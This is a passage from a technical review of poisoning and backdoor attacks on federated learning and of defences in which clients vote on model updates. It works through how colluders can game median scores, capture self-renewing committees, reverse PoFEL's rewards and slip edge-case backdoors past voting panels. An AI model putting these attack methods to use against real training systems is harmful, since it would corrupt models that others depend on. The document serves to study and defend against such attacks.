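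Mugunthan and colleagues tested collusion with 50 clients. The colluding minority gave each other perfect scores, which lowered their grades for judgement so much that they ended up below the honest clients overall. Colluders who gave less extreme scores would do better. The median depends only on the order of the scores, so if honest clients score a partner's model between 0.75 and 0.84, a false score of 0.85 raises the median as much as a score of 1 does. The false score then differs from the median by only about 0.05, which gives the colluder a grade for judgement of 0.82.

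Taking the median limits how much colluders can raise each other's scores. With 20 colluders among 100 clients, a colluder's score rises from the median of the scores honest clients give it to about the 63rd percentile of those scores. With 45 colluders it reaches the 92nd percentile, and if more than half of the clients collude, they can set it to any value.

*PoFEL* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2023) rewards voters for predicting how others will vote. The voters are edge servers, computers that each combine the updates of nearby devices. Each votes for the server whose model is most similar to the overall average. The vote only decides which server records the round on the blockchain and earns a reward, so it doesn't remove poisoned models. It is meant to choose the winner fairly even if someone bribes voters, as long as fewer than half of them can be bribed.

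Each server also predicts what share of the votes every candidate will get. A server that votes for candidate $v$ scores

$$\ln\frac{x_v}{y_v} + \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{p_j}{x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is candidate $j$'s actual share, $p_j$ is this server's prediction and $y_j$ is the geometric mean of all the predictions. The first term rewards voting for a candidate that did better than expected, and the second penalises bad predictions. Servers with low scores over the last 20 rounds lose voting weight.

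PoFEL fills in the predictions automatically, with 99% for the server's own choice in the tests. If all servers do this and the votes split between two candidates with shares $a$ and $b$, the score of a server in the first group simplifies to

$$b \ln\frac{a}{b}$$

This is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, so the rule again rewards the majority. If 30% of the servers cast false votes for the same candidate, they score −0.59 per round and the honest servers score 0.25.

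The attackers can reverse this result by predicting the actual split of 70% to 30%. If the honest servers still predict 99%, the attackers score about 5.1 per round and the honest servers −2.2. With the test settings, the attackers' 30% of the votes would outweigh the other 70% from the second round on. Li, Hu and Wang don't consider this attack, because they assume that malicious servers also predict 99% for their own choice. Even under that assumption, they found coordinated false votes harder to suppress than random ones.

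Bittensor, an open network that pays participants in tokens for AI work, also rewards agreement. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes how validators score the work and the network takes a median weighted by each validator's stake. The network then cuts back outlying scores and pays validators less if they deviate from the consensus. The design is meant to withstand collusion by validators with up to half of the total stake. The participants being scored run models instead of training a shared one, so Bittensor is only partly comparable to voting in federated learning.

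### Committees that choose their successors

In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a committee of clients votes on each update. Each member tests the update on its own data, and the median accuracy becomes the update's score. The clients whose updates score highest form the next committee. Members don't train while they serve, so the committee changes every round.

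Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a mostly honest first committee protects all later rounds. A poisoned update needs support from more than half of the committee, so it gets a low score and its sender wins no seat on the next committee. That committee is therefore honest too, and so on.

The same mechanism protects a committee with a malicious majority. Six malicious members out of ten can give their partners perfect scores and everyone else zero, so the partners control the next committee. The six then return to training, and the new committee votes them back in. Twelve colluding clients could therefore control a committee of ten indefinitely. In BaFFLe, the server draws a new panel at random each round, so an unlucky draw affects only that round.

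Attackers can also win seats by training honestly at first. Li, Chen and colleagues consider this but assume that the attack begins only once the attackers hold half of the seats. With uneven data, a smaller group can take over. Suppose four of the ten members are malicious. Because their data differ, the six honest members measure accuracies of 70%, 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% and 80% for any properly trained update. The four malicious members score their partners' updates at 100% and all others at 0%.

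| Sender | Scores, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' partner | 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 79% |
| Honest client | 0, 0, 0, 0, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 | 71% |

Every partner now ranks above every honest client, although all of them trained equally well. In the running example, the 16 malicious clients outside the committee could fill all ten seats of the next committee. If the first committee is drawn at random from the 100 clients, it has four or more malicious members about 11% of the time.

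Li, Chen and colleagues tested collusion on FEMNIST with 900 simulated devices. Malicious clients sent random noise as updates, and malicious committee members gave these updates scores of 90% to 100%. The system withstood a larger share of malicious devices than plain averaging or a parameter-by-parameter median. But because the malicious clients sent noise, the test did not cover the more dangerous strategy of trying to earn committee seats.

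They also consider drawing the next committee at random from the clients whose updates passed. They expect this to resist attacks less well, because a malicious client can get a seat by sending one acceptable update. However, it would stop a captured committee from picking its successors. Old models also stay on the blockchain, so honest clients could return to one if they noticed the attack.

### Voting on a detector

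*FIDELIS* uses a vote to choose the model that will judge the updates. Each client trains a candidate, called a judge model, on a public dataset. The judge model is an isolation forest, which identifies outliers as the points that take few random splits to separate from the rest. Its inputs are 45 statistics about how an update's gradients behave.

The clients test every candidate detector on public data known to be clean and give it a 1 if it raises no alarm. They encrypt these votes and add them up without decrypting any single one, so no client can see how the others voted before the count. Throughout training, all clients run the detector with the most votes on every update and vote according to its result.

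The test for choosing a judge has a serious gap because it uses only clean data. A judge that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score, so an attacker could submit one and tie for first place. If it won, honest clients would run it and approve every poisoned update. Adding known poisoned updates to the test would expose such a judge.

The experiments tested only label flipping and included no rigged judges. A quarter of the clients relabelled some pictures of dogs as cats. After the first few rounds, the judge caught 95% to 100% of the poisoned updates, but its F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%. Together, these figures imply that it also flagged roughly a quarter of the honest updates. Even so, the shared model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of the clients malicious, probably because the clients had similar data, so losing some honest updates did little harm.

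### Agreeing on what arrived

Without a trusted server, a client could send a clean update to some clients and a poisoned one to others. Blockchains and similar systems can make sure that everyone counts the same updates and votes, but they don't establish whether any of those updates are safe.

In *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), clients pass models to their neighbours, who pass them on, a method called gossip. Each client also signs a record of what it received and from whom. Some clients, called full nodes, collect these records and reconstruct how the models spread. From this history, they calculate how each participant would vote on whether a given model had reached enough of the network, so nobody has to send a vote.

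More than two thirds of the full nodes must vote to confirm a model before anyone can use it. This protection holds if fewer than a third of the full nodes are malicious. The system also excludes a client that signs two different models for the same round. The nodes' vote can't detect a backdoor in a model that everyone received correctly.

Clients therefore check the models separately. Before passing a model on, a client tests whether its size and direction fit those of earlier accepted updates. After the vote, the client runs the model on private clean data and looks for unusual changes in the outputs. The table shows the results of these checks on invalid updates in one experiment, including old updates that lazy clients had resent.

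| Result | Handwritten digits | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by size | 150 | 180 |
| Caught by direction | 88 | 104 |
| Caught by the private test | 50 | 61 |
| Missed | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 300 | 360 |

The size and direction tests caught 79% of the invalid updates in both tasks, before any vote took place. The private test caught about four fifths of the rest, and the vote established which updates everyone could use. The exact shares depend on the mix of attacks that Taherpour and Wang chose, and only two of the 15 clients in their default setup were malicious.

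### Coalitions among neighbours

Without a server, each client may see only its neighbours' updates, so a small group can form a local majority. Bouhaddi and Adi simulated this in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), with 50 clients that had about four neighbours each. In the basic defence, a client compares each neighbour's update with the median of all of them and gradually raises its trust in those that stay close. Colluding neighbours send similar updates, which moves the median towards them and makes them look reliable.

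The basic defence caught a lone malicious neighbour more than 65% of the time. It caught 42% of malicious neighbours when 40% of the neighbours colluded, and 18% when all of them did.

The full defence also measures the loss of the client's model on the client's own data, and treats close agreement among trusted neighbours as suspicious if that loss is high. The client then gives its own model 95% of the weight for ten rounds and gradually increases the neighbours' weight if the loss falls. This raised detection above 90% in every scenario, even when all the neighbours were malicious.

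That is a large improvement, and it comes from evidence that the coalition doesn't control. But a backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions intact wouldn't raise the client's loss, so it wouldn't trigger the alarm. An honest neighbourhood could trigger the alarm falsely if the client's own data were unusual. Bouhaddi and Adi don't report how often their defence wrongly accuses honest neighbours.

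### Fake identities

All these defences rely on a limit to the malicious share of voters, which an attacker can exceed by opening accounts freely. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that ignoring new accounts until other clients vouch for them can't solve this problem if the trust scores are symmetric. Symmetric scores depend only on the pattern of ratings between accounts, not on which account is which.

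Copying the network shows why. Suppose 100 clients rate one another, and an attacker registers 100 new accounts that rate one another in exactly the same pattern. A symmetric rule can't tell the copy from the original, so the best account in the copy gets the same score as the most trusted honest client. The attacker gets this score without doing any useful work. (A rule that gives everyone the same score avoids the problem, but it is no use as a measure of trust.)

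Asymmetric rules can resist the attack by measuring trust from a starting point that the attacker can't copy. For example, a consortium could follow chains of ratings outwards from one founding hospital and score each chain by its lowest rating. If honest clients rate an attacker's original account at 0.3, no fake account that depends on it can score above 0.3, however highly the fake accounts rate one another.

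This limits the trust each account can have, but not their total. If the server weights updates by trust, 50 fake accounts at 0.3 have as much weight as 15 fully trusted clients. A server would also have to cap the combined weight of accounts that depend on the same source. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks in which participants do work for one another.

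Blockchains often avoid the problem by allocating votes by tokens instead of by accounts. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) describes systems in which a decision needs two thirds of the total voting weight, and each participant's weight depends on its stake. If weight is proportional to stake, an attacker who splits 100 tokens among ten accounts gains no extra weight. But a rich attacker can buy more tokens, and a hospital with valuable data but few tokens has little influence.

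The scheme by Dong and colleagues gives each account one vote, so its stake works more like an entry deposit. At 8 tokens per account, the attacker in the running example could stake 61 more accounts for 488 tokens and outnumber the 80 honest clients by one. Whenever the attacker wins, it gets its stake back, plus fines from honest voters.

Fines are also hard to design when one attacker can hide behind several accounts. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study blockchains in which participants use their stake to secure additional services. An attacker can keep some of its identities out of an attack or attack with several at once, and the paper proves that no system of fines can prevent both strategies. The result doesn't directly cover votes on updates, but a voting scheme that fines accounts individually faces a similar difficulty.

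A consortium can avoid most of this by checking who its members are. BlockFLow admits only accounts on an approved list and leaves it to the members to verify that each participant controls only one. Checking 100 hospitals or banks takes a modest amount of paperwork. An open network of phones would need some other way to tie each account to a single person or device.

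## Poisoning attacks put to the test

Designers of voting schemes usually choose their own test attacks, and few include voters who lie. FLShield, a client voting scheme presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, is an exception. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) tested it against attackers who poisoned their updates and cast false votes in the same round. They assume that the attacker runs Sybil identities and replaces each one after it attacks. A trust score built over many rounds would be useless against such an attacker, so FLShield judges each round independently.

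### How FLShield works

FLShield's voters test mixtures of updates. In one version, the server builds a mixture for each client from 25% of that client's update and 75% of a weighted average of the others. Updates that point in a similar direction to the client's get more weight, and those that point the opposite way get none. In the other version, the server sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster, which leaves fewer models to test.

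Mixing hides individual updates from the voters. The vote also depends on it, since the defence failed when voters tested unmixed updates. Kabir and colleagues say this is because a model trained on one client's data does poorly on other data.

For each mixture $w'$ and each class $y$, a voter reports how far the loss on its own examples falls compared with the current model $w_t$:

$$\ell_y = L_y(w_t) - L_y(w')$$

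Each voter uses 10 to 30 examples per class and skips classes with fewer than 10. The server estimates the missing values from the other reports and discards reports that differ too much from the rest. It averages the remaining reports and scores each mixture by its worst class. The server keeps the better half of the mixtures, clips the original updates that went into them to a norm limit, and averages the clipped updates.

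Scoring by the worst class matters when an attack targets only one class. Suppose a poisoned mixture improves nine classes by 0.05 and worsens the tenth by 0.20, while an honest mixture improves all ten by 0.02. The poisoned mixture has the better average (0.025 against 0.02) but the lower worst-class score (−0.20 against 0.02). In a test where attackers labelled cars as trucks, the final model recognised 83.6% of cars when the server scored by the worst class and 73.0% when it used the average.

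Averaging the original updates rather than the accepted mixtures also matters. When the server averaged the mixtures, the backdoor worked on 51% of its inputs, even though malicious updates made up only 8.6% of the result. When the server averaged the original updates, the backdoor worked on 0.4%.

FLShield always discards about half of the updates. In the running example, the version with one mixture per client would discard at least 30 of the 80 honest updates, the same as Snowball. A voter that tested all 100 mixtures would also have to download as much as a voter in CrowdGuard.

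### What FLShield withstood

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious. In the reversal attack, malicious clients send the honest average with its sign reversed. In the backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one of four parts of a trigger, and the attacker uses the whole trigger later.

| Defence | Accuracy, reversed updates | Cars recognised, flipped labels | Backdoor success, split trigger |
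|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.3% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| FLAME | 79.6% | 48.9% | 4.7% |
| FLTrust | 80.1% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| FLShield, clusters | 80.8% | 81.1% | 1.7% |
| FLShield, one mixture per client | 80.8% | 83.6% | 1.7% |
| Perfect filter | 79.1% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

Against reversed updates, the vote is barely more effective than FLAME and FLTrust, which don't use voting. Its advantage is clearest against flipped labels, where the model misses more than 40% of cars with either of the other defences.

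Kabir and colleagues also gave malicious voters full knowledge of the scheme and good estimates of the honest reports. One group of attackers searched for false reports that would promote poisoned mixtures while staying close to the honest reports. Another started from truthful reports and changed them as little as possible. Neither group did much harm. In the worst case, the cluster version caught 90% of the malicious updates instead of all of them, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 1.7% to 2.5%.

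The step that discards unusual reports is essential, because malicious clients can otherwise control the vote and make it worse than no defence. Without this step, false votes cut the share of cars recognised to 15.7%, far below the 50.7% achieved by plain averaging. The server caught 10% of the malicious updates and kept 27% of the honest ones, which would fit a round in which it kept nine of ten malicious updates and four of 15 honest ones.

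When voters reported changes in accuracy instead of loss, 26% of the malicious mixtures passed, up from none. Accuracy falls only when a prediction flips from right to wrong, so it misses smaller shifts in the model's confidence. Schemes such as BaFFLe, whose voters count errors, may have the same weakness.

The results held on Fashion-MNIST when the share of malicious clients varied from 10% to 45%, and under two kinds of uneven data. Using ten voters worked slightly worse than using 15 or more. On a loan dataset, the split-trigger backdoor more often got past the version with one mixture per client. The scheme works only for classification, and Kabir and colleagues did not test any attacks that hide in the normal spread of honest updates.

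### Random and reversed updates

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers a wider range of attacks, but none of its 17 defences lets clients vote. It also leaves out FLARE, Snowball, FedCmp and the schemes that vote on single parameters. It is most useful for judging norm limits and similarity tests, though it reports averages over many defences or attacks rather than a result for each pair of attack and defence.

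The crudest attackers send random numbers or reverse their updates. Suppose the honest clients in the running example send updates with an average of $g$, and the 20 attackers each send $-\lambda g$. The combined update is

$$0.8\,g - 0.2\,\lambda g = (0.8 - 0.2\lambda)\,g$$

At $\lambda = 1$, training continues at 60% of its normal speed. At $\lambda = 4$ it stops, and above 4 it runs backwards. A limit on the norm of each update can keep $\lambda$ small, but it protects less when data are uneven across clients, because honest updates then partly cancel. Their average may be only a quarter as long as a typical update, in which case an attack with $\lambda = 4$ stays within the limit.

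These attacks remain effective against many defences. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the benchmark's defences was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% with random updates and 54.2% with reversed ones. FLTrust's formula gives reversed updates no weight. Clients that test a reversed update would see losses rise in every class, so even a simple vote should catch it. FedVote's tests showed that vote counts can also work.

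### Flipped labels

A client that trains normally on mislabelled examples sends an update of ordinary length, so a norm limit has no effect on it. If the client flips the labels of only one class, the update still reflects correct labels for all the others and points largely in the right direction. This probably explains why FLTrust and FLAME scored low on cars.

A voter has to check accuracy on each class separately. In the FLShield tests, plain averaging reached 76.2% overall accuracy under this attack, only 2.6 percentage points below the perfect filter, although the model missed half of the cars. A voter that reports only overall accuracy could easily mistake a gap this small for normal variation.

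Flipping labels is also a comparatively weak attack, so testing a scheme against it alone gives little evidence that the scheme resists poisoning. In the benchmark, label flipping succeeded on 27% of its targets with handwritten digits and 9% with CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences.

### Model replacement and other backdoors

In model replacement, the attacker can train the backdoored update to look normal before multiplying it, by minimising

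$$\alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{unusual}}$$

where the first term covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and the second penalises differences from an honest update. A lower $\alpha$ makes the update harder to notice but usually weakens the backdoor.

Norm limits remove the advantage of multiplying an update, and BaFFLe's voters caught most of these attacks. But an attacker with many clients doesn't need to multiply updates. The benchmark's most successful backdoor attack adds a trigger to part of each malicious client's training data. It worked on 73% of its inputs with digits and 74% with CIFAR-10, while model replacement worked on 58% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's simplicity, since it has few settings to tune.

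Among the defences that don't vote, those that combine several techniques did best. FLAME, which groups updates by angle, clips them and adds noise, held the average success rate of backdoor and targeted attacks to 22% on digits and 18% on CIFAR-10. With Multi-Krum, the rate was 9% on CIFAR-10 but 33% on digits.

Voters can detect a backdoor without having the trigger if learning the backdoor slows down learning of the main task. Kabir and colleagues found such a trade-off, and malicious mixtures passed the vote only when very few of the 64 examples in each training batch carried the trigger. With fewer than eight, the backdoor didn't work well even under plain averaging, and with four it succeeded on 3.3% of inputs with the trigger. The threshold may differ for other triggers or for attackers who train for longer.

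In networks without a server, the attacker's position also matters. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* that controlling the best-connected 5% of clients was enough to plant a backdoor. Their defence sets separate norm limits for a client's own updates and its neighbours' updates, so that the client relies more on its own.

### A Little Is Enough

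Baruch and colleagues published this attack in 2019. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each parameter $j$, then all send a value slightly off the mean, such as $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$. They choose $z$ so that enough honest clients lie even further out on the same side to form a majority together with the attackers. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, $z$ is the largest number for which

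$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, the right side is 49/80 and $z$ is about 0.29. With 40 attackers it would be 0.90.

A norm limit would not normally shorten such an update, and similarity tests can even score it above honest ones. Suppose honest values vary independently around the mean, and take a typical honest update's distance from the mean as 1. The malicious updates are then only 0.29 from the mean. Any two honest updates are about 1.41 apart, but an honest and a malicious one are only about 1.04 apart, so every honest client's nearest neighbours are the attackers.

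This also undermines vote counts. If each of the 100 updates votes for its 50 nearest neighbours, every malicious update gets 99 votes and the average honest one gets 38. A server that kept the 50 updates with the most votes would keep all 20 malicious ones. FLARE compares internal outputs instead of parameters and may do better, but an attacker could try to imitate the average output in the same way.

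Clients that test updates would also have trouble detecting the attack. It moves the average by only 0.06 standard deviations per parameter, so a vote on the averaged model would probably not detect it in a single round. Testing a malicious update on its own may not expose it either, because it is close to the honest average and may perform better than many honest updates.

The damage depends heavily on how uneven the data are. In one of the benchmark's training settings on digits, average accuracy under this attack was 88.7% with evenly distributed data and 31.6% with uneven data. Without an attack, the figures were 96.9% and 93.7%. Uneven data increase the spread of honest updates, which lets the attackers' updates deviate further without standing out. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula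 for $z$, which gave values too small for that dataset, and say that an attacker would have to tune $z$ by hand.

### Updates optimised against a known defence

Some attackers search for the most harmful update that the defence will still accept. The Min-Max attack pushes an update in a harmful direction until its greatest distance from any honest update equals the greatest distance between two honest ones. In the simplified picture above, the update could move a full standard deviation from the mean in every parameter, about three and a half times as far as with A Little Is Enough. The Fang attack, designed against defences such as Krum, simulates the server's rule and adjusts the update until the rule selects it.

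The search can be slow. In the benchmark, the Fang attack took 97 times as long as ordinary training. But it lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.5%, about as far as random updates did, and it worked well whether data was distributed evenly or unevenly among clients.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why one type of defence is rarely enough against backdoors. Rules that exclude or limit unusual updates work best when a malicious update is far from the honest ones, so an attacker can weaken them by making its update more like the honest ones. The server can remove a weakly planted backdoor by training the averaged model a little further on clean data, but removing a strongly planted one this way would damage the model. Either type of defence alone therefore lets a range of attacks through.

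The tests assume an attacker that knows the rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. One to four malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break the existing defences tested. Combining a rule such as Krum or FLAME with further training on clean data stopped every attack tried. The further training used 2,000 images, slightly fewer than the average client had.

Votes that exclude updates belong to the first type, so they probably have the same gap. A server with clean data could train the model further after the vote. Voting on individual parameters can fail even without a backdoor, as it did in Federated Rank Learning when attackers concentrated on close votes.

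### Slow and changing attacks

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes an attack called PoisonedFL, in which malicious clients evade current defences by keeping their updates consistent over many rounds. It also mentions malicious clients that leave and reconnect with a new strategy, which would defeat a trust score tied to an account.

Attackers can also switch between honest and poisoned updates, which keeps their trust scores high and makes the number of poisoned updates in each round unpredictable. If each of the 20 attackers in the running example tosses a coin every round to decide which kind to send, the server usually receives between 6 and 14 poisoned updates. A rule that always removes 20 updates would discard some honest ones.

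Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for this case in *EnCAgg*. The server must know for certain that at least two clients are honest. It reduces every update to the two directions in which the updates differ most, then groups updates that lie close together, using the distances between the known honest clients to decide what counts as close. The server treats the group that contains these clients, or lies nearest to them, as honest. A small neural network then places artificial points around the edge of that group, so that honest updates slightly further out can join it in a second grouping. The server averages only the real updates in the final group.

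The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Each malicious client decides in every round whether to attack.

| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | A Little Is Enough, 60% malicious | Min-Max, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| Median of each parameter | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
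| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

EnCAgg's results at 60% are impressive, and they are possible because it uses known honest clients as the standard instead of the majority. A consortium might have two members it trusts enough for this, but an open network of phones would not.

The results at 10% are harder to interpret because the original formula for A Little Is Enough gives $z = 0$, meaning no attack, when two of the 20 clients are attackers. The researchers must have tested a stronger version under the same name, which would explain why Krum detected it and plain averaging collapsed.

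They also designed an attack that looks normal in the two directions EnCAgg examines and does its damage in the others. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy, probably on digit data. The other aggregation rules reached 70% to 76%, although the attack was not designed against them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that defences like FLShield degrade badly when attackers change their behaviour. They did not test FLShield, and they describe it alongside defences that need clean data on the server, although FLShield does not need any. FLShield keeps no record of clients, so an attacker should gain little by switching between honest and poisoned rounds. FLShield would still discard half of the updates in a round with no poisoned updates, and it would fail if most of the updates in a round were malicious.

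Slow attacks are more worrying for voting among clients. FLShield's voters measure changes only from the current model, so their baseline shifts as the model does, as in BaFFLe. Keeping one old, trusted model for comparison might help, though honest training would also move the current model away from it.

### Attacks against defences

In this table, "tested" means that a study ran the attack against the named defence or another of the same kind. "Inferred" means that the entry is based only on how the defence works.

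| Attack | Norm limit | Similarity test | Votes by clients | Vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or reversed updates | Helps somewhat (tested, as part of an average) | FLTrust holds (tested) | FLShield holds (tested) | FedVote holds (tested) |
| Flipped labels | Little help (inferred) | FLTrust and FLAME mostly fail with 40% malicious (tested) | FLShield holds (tested) | FedVote holds against general damage (tested) |
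| Multiplied updates | Failed with a sixth of clients malicious (tested) | FLTrust holds (tested) | BaFFLe mostly holds if voters are honest (tested) | Hold if the updates are far from honest ones (inferred) |
| Backdoors of ordinary size | Little help (tested, as part of an average) | Mixed results (tested) | FLShield and CrowdGuard hold (tested) | Snowball holds (tested) |
| A Little Is Enough | No effect (inferred) | Krum holds, FLTrust fails with 10% malicious (tested) | Probably weak (inferred) | Probably fail (inferred) |
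| Optimised against the defence | Caps the damage per round (inferred) | Mixed results (tested) | FLShield holds against false reports (tested) | Federated Rank Learning fails, FLARE held against one attacker (tested) |
| Attackers who switch on and off | Caps the damage per round (inferred) | EnCAgg holds, FLTrust fails (tested) | Hold if each round stands alone (inferred) | Hold if each round stands alone (inferred) |
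| Slow, steady shifts | Damage adds up (inferred) | Probably weak (inferred) | Probably weak (inferred) | Probably weak (inferred) |

The tests behind these entries used different datasets and shares of attackers, so "holds" in one column is not directly comparable with "holds" in another. Client voting has worked well against attacks that visibly change the model's behaviour on ordinary data. The main gap is that its performance against small, coordinated shifts is still mostly guesswork.

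### How to run a fair test

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, on which models resist poisoning fairly well without any defence. About half used evenly distributed data, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random updates or flipped labels. Only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

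A fair test of a voting scheme needs to go further, because the attackers also vote. It should include the following:

1. **Attackers who poison and lie together.** The same malicious clients should send poisoned updates and cast false votes, and they should be able to lie only when they expect to win. They should also try blocking clean updates, since a scheme can stop every backdoor and still let attackers halt training.
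2. **An attacker that knows the rule.** It should know the quorum, the thresholds and the honest updates, and adjust its own updates and votes to them. One failed attempt proves little. In a test of the backdoor detector *BoBa* (2024), an attack designed against it succeeded on 0.04% of inputs, compared with 0.015% for the ordinary attack, but the paper acknowledges that many other strategies are possible.
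3. **Several attacker shares and degrees of uneven data.** For the running example, 1%, 10%, 20% and 40% malicious clients would cover both a single bad member and a large coalition. Each share should be combined with even, moderately uneven and very uneven data.
4. **Runs without attackers.** These show how many honest updates the scheme rejects and how much accuracy that costs.
5. **Simple rules for comparison.** A norm limit and a similarity test should face the same attacks on the same data. If the voting scheme also clips updates, one set of runs should keep the clipping and remove the vote.

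Tests should include a share of malicious clients that is realistic for the intended use. Khan and colleagues simulated a large deployment using posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 clients training in each round. An attack limited to a realistic share of clients had no effect even on plain averaging. A voting scheme can't provide any benefit in such a setting, even if it performs well when 40% of clients are malicious.

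Six attacks, four attacker shares and three degrees of uneven data make 72 combinations. Running each five times with different random draws takes 360 training runs per defence. A small team could start with a few combinations and use most of its computing time on the attacks that come closest to succeeding.

Repeated testing matters most when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a vote misses fewer than 1% of attacks, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a miss. Attempts in successive rounds of one training run share the same data and nearly the same model, so 300 of them provide less evidence than 300 independent attempts.

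For each combination, the tester should report backdoor success, overall and per-class accuracy on clean data, the share of honest updates rejected and the number of rounds lost, along with how much each varies between runs. Neither backdoor success nor the share of honest updates rejected is meaningful alone, because a server can reduce the first to zero by rejecting every update and the second to zero by accepting every update.

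## Rare data: lost honest updates and missed backdoors

Clients judge a model by the examples they hold. If an attack affects only inputs that few clients have, most voters will find nothing wrong and approve the poisoned model. If an honest client trains on data that few others have, its update looks strange to most voters and may make the model slightly worse on their examples, so they may reject it. Both mistakes happen because most voters lack the relevant examples, and making voters stricter or more lenient reduces one mistake but increases the other.

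### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which exploit this gap. An input $x$ is an edge case if its probability under the normal data, $P(x)$, is at most some small number $p$. The definition excludes inputs with a probability of zero because those are easier to detect. Although edge cases are rare, a normal model usually gets them right.

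In one test, the attacker collected photos of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so honest training doesn't correct the error and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal it. In another test, the attacker took handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records and labelled them as 1s.

The attacker trains on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples. The backdoor is weak if the mixture has too few rare examples or only rare ones. In a stronger version, the attacker repeatedly pulls its parameters back to within a fixed distance of the shared model during training, so that a norm limit has little effect on the update. With careful tuning, this version got past a norm limit, Krum and Multi-Krum. Krum even helped the attacker, because it discards all the other updates when it selects the poisoned one. The attack succeeded with 0.5% to 1% of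 clients malicious.

Honest clients weaken the attack if they hold some of the rare examples with correct labels, because their training erases the backdoor. But the attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples.

Wang and colleagues also prove that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This worst-case result doesn't rule out tests that usually work.

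### How many voters have a relevant example

Suppose an attacker targets 1 input in 1,000. Ten honest voters each have 200 test examples, drawn independently from the normal data, and a single targeted example is enough to make a voter reject the model. The chance that a given voter has one is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} = 18.1\%$$

The panel has 2,000 examples in total, so the chance that at least one voter has a targeted example is $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or 86%. The chance that at least five voters do is only

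$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.181^k\, 0.819^{10-k} = 2.2\%$$

A panel with a quorum of 5 therefore nearly always accepts the backdoored model, although at least one of its voters can usually detect the backdoor. A lower quorum would let those few voters reject the model, but it would also let a few malicious voters reject a clean one. The last column of the table shows how often a panel drawn from the running example, with 20 malicious clients among 100, has enough malicious voters to reject a clean model.

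| Rejections required | Backdoor caught, all voters honest | Malicious voters can block a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 90% |
| 2 | 57% | 64% |
| 3 | 27% | 32% |
| 4 | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The two columns are close because about 18% of honest voters have a relevant example and 20% of clients are malicious. No quorum can separate two groups of about the same size. The usual quorum limits don't help, because more than 80% of the honest voters judge this model wrongly.

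More test data would make the backdoor easier to catch. If each voter had about 1,050 examples, a quorum of 5 would catch it 90% of the time. For a backdoor on 1 input in 10,000, each voter would need about 10,500 examples for the same detection rate.

The example also understates the voters' difficulty. One wrong answer in 200 changes a voter's error rate by half a percentage point, which may look like normal variation. Rare data may also be concentrated in a few places, such as the one hospital that treats a certain disease. If five of the 100 clients hold all the relevant examples, 58% of random panels include none of them. A quorum of 5 would then work only if the server drew all five, a chance of about three in a million.

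### Tests of voting against rare backdoors

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, along with a semantic backdoor, which uses a natural feature of the image as its trigger.

| Defence | Edge-case backdoor success | Semantic backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.7% | 100% |
| FLShield, clusters | 9.2% | 0% |
| FLShield, one mixture per client | 7.7% | 0% |
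| Perfect filter | 8.7% | 0% |

The edge-case rates are all multiples of 1/196, so the test probably used 196 images. The attack would then have succeeded on 18 and 15 of them against FLShield's two versions, and on 17 against the perfect filter. Differences of one or two images are too small to distinguish FLShield's performance from the perfect filter's.

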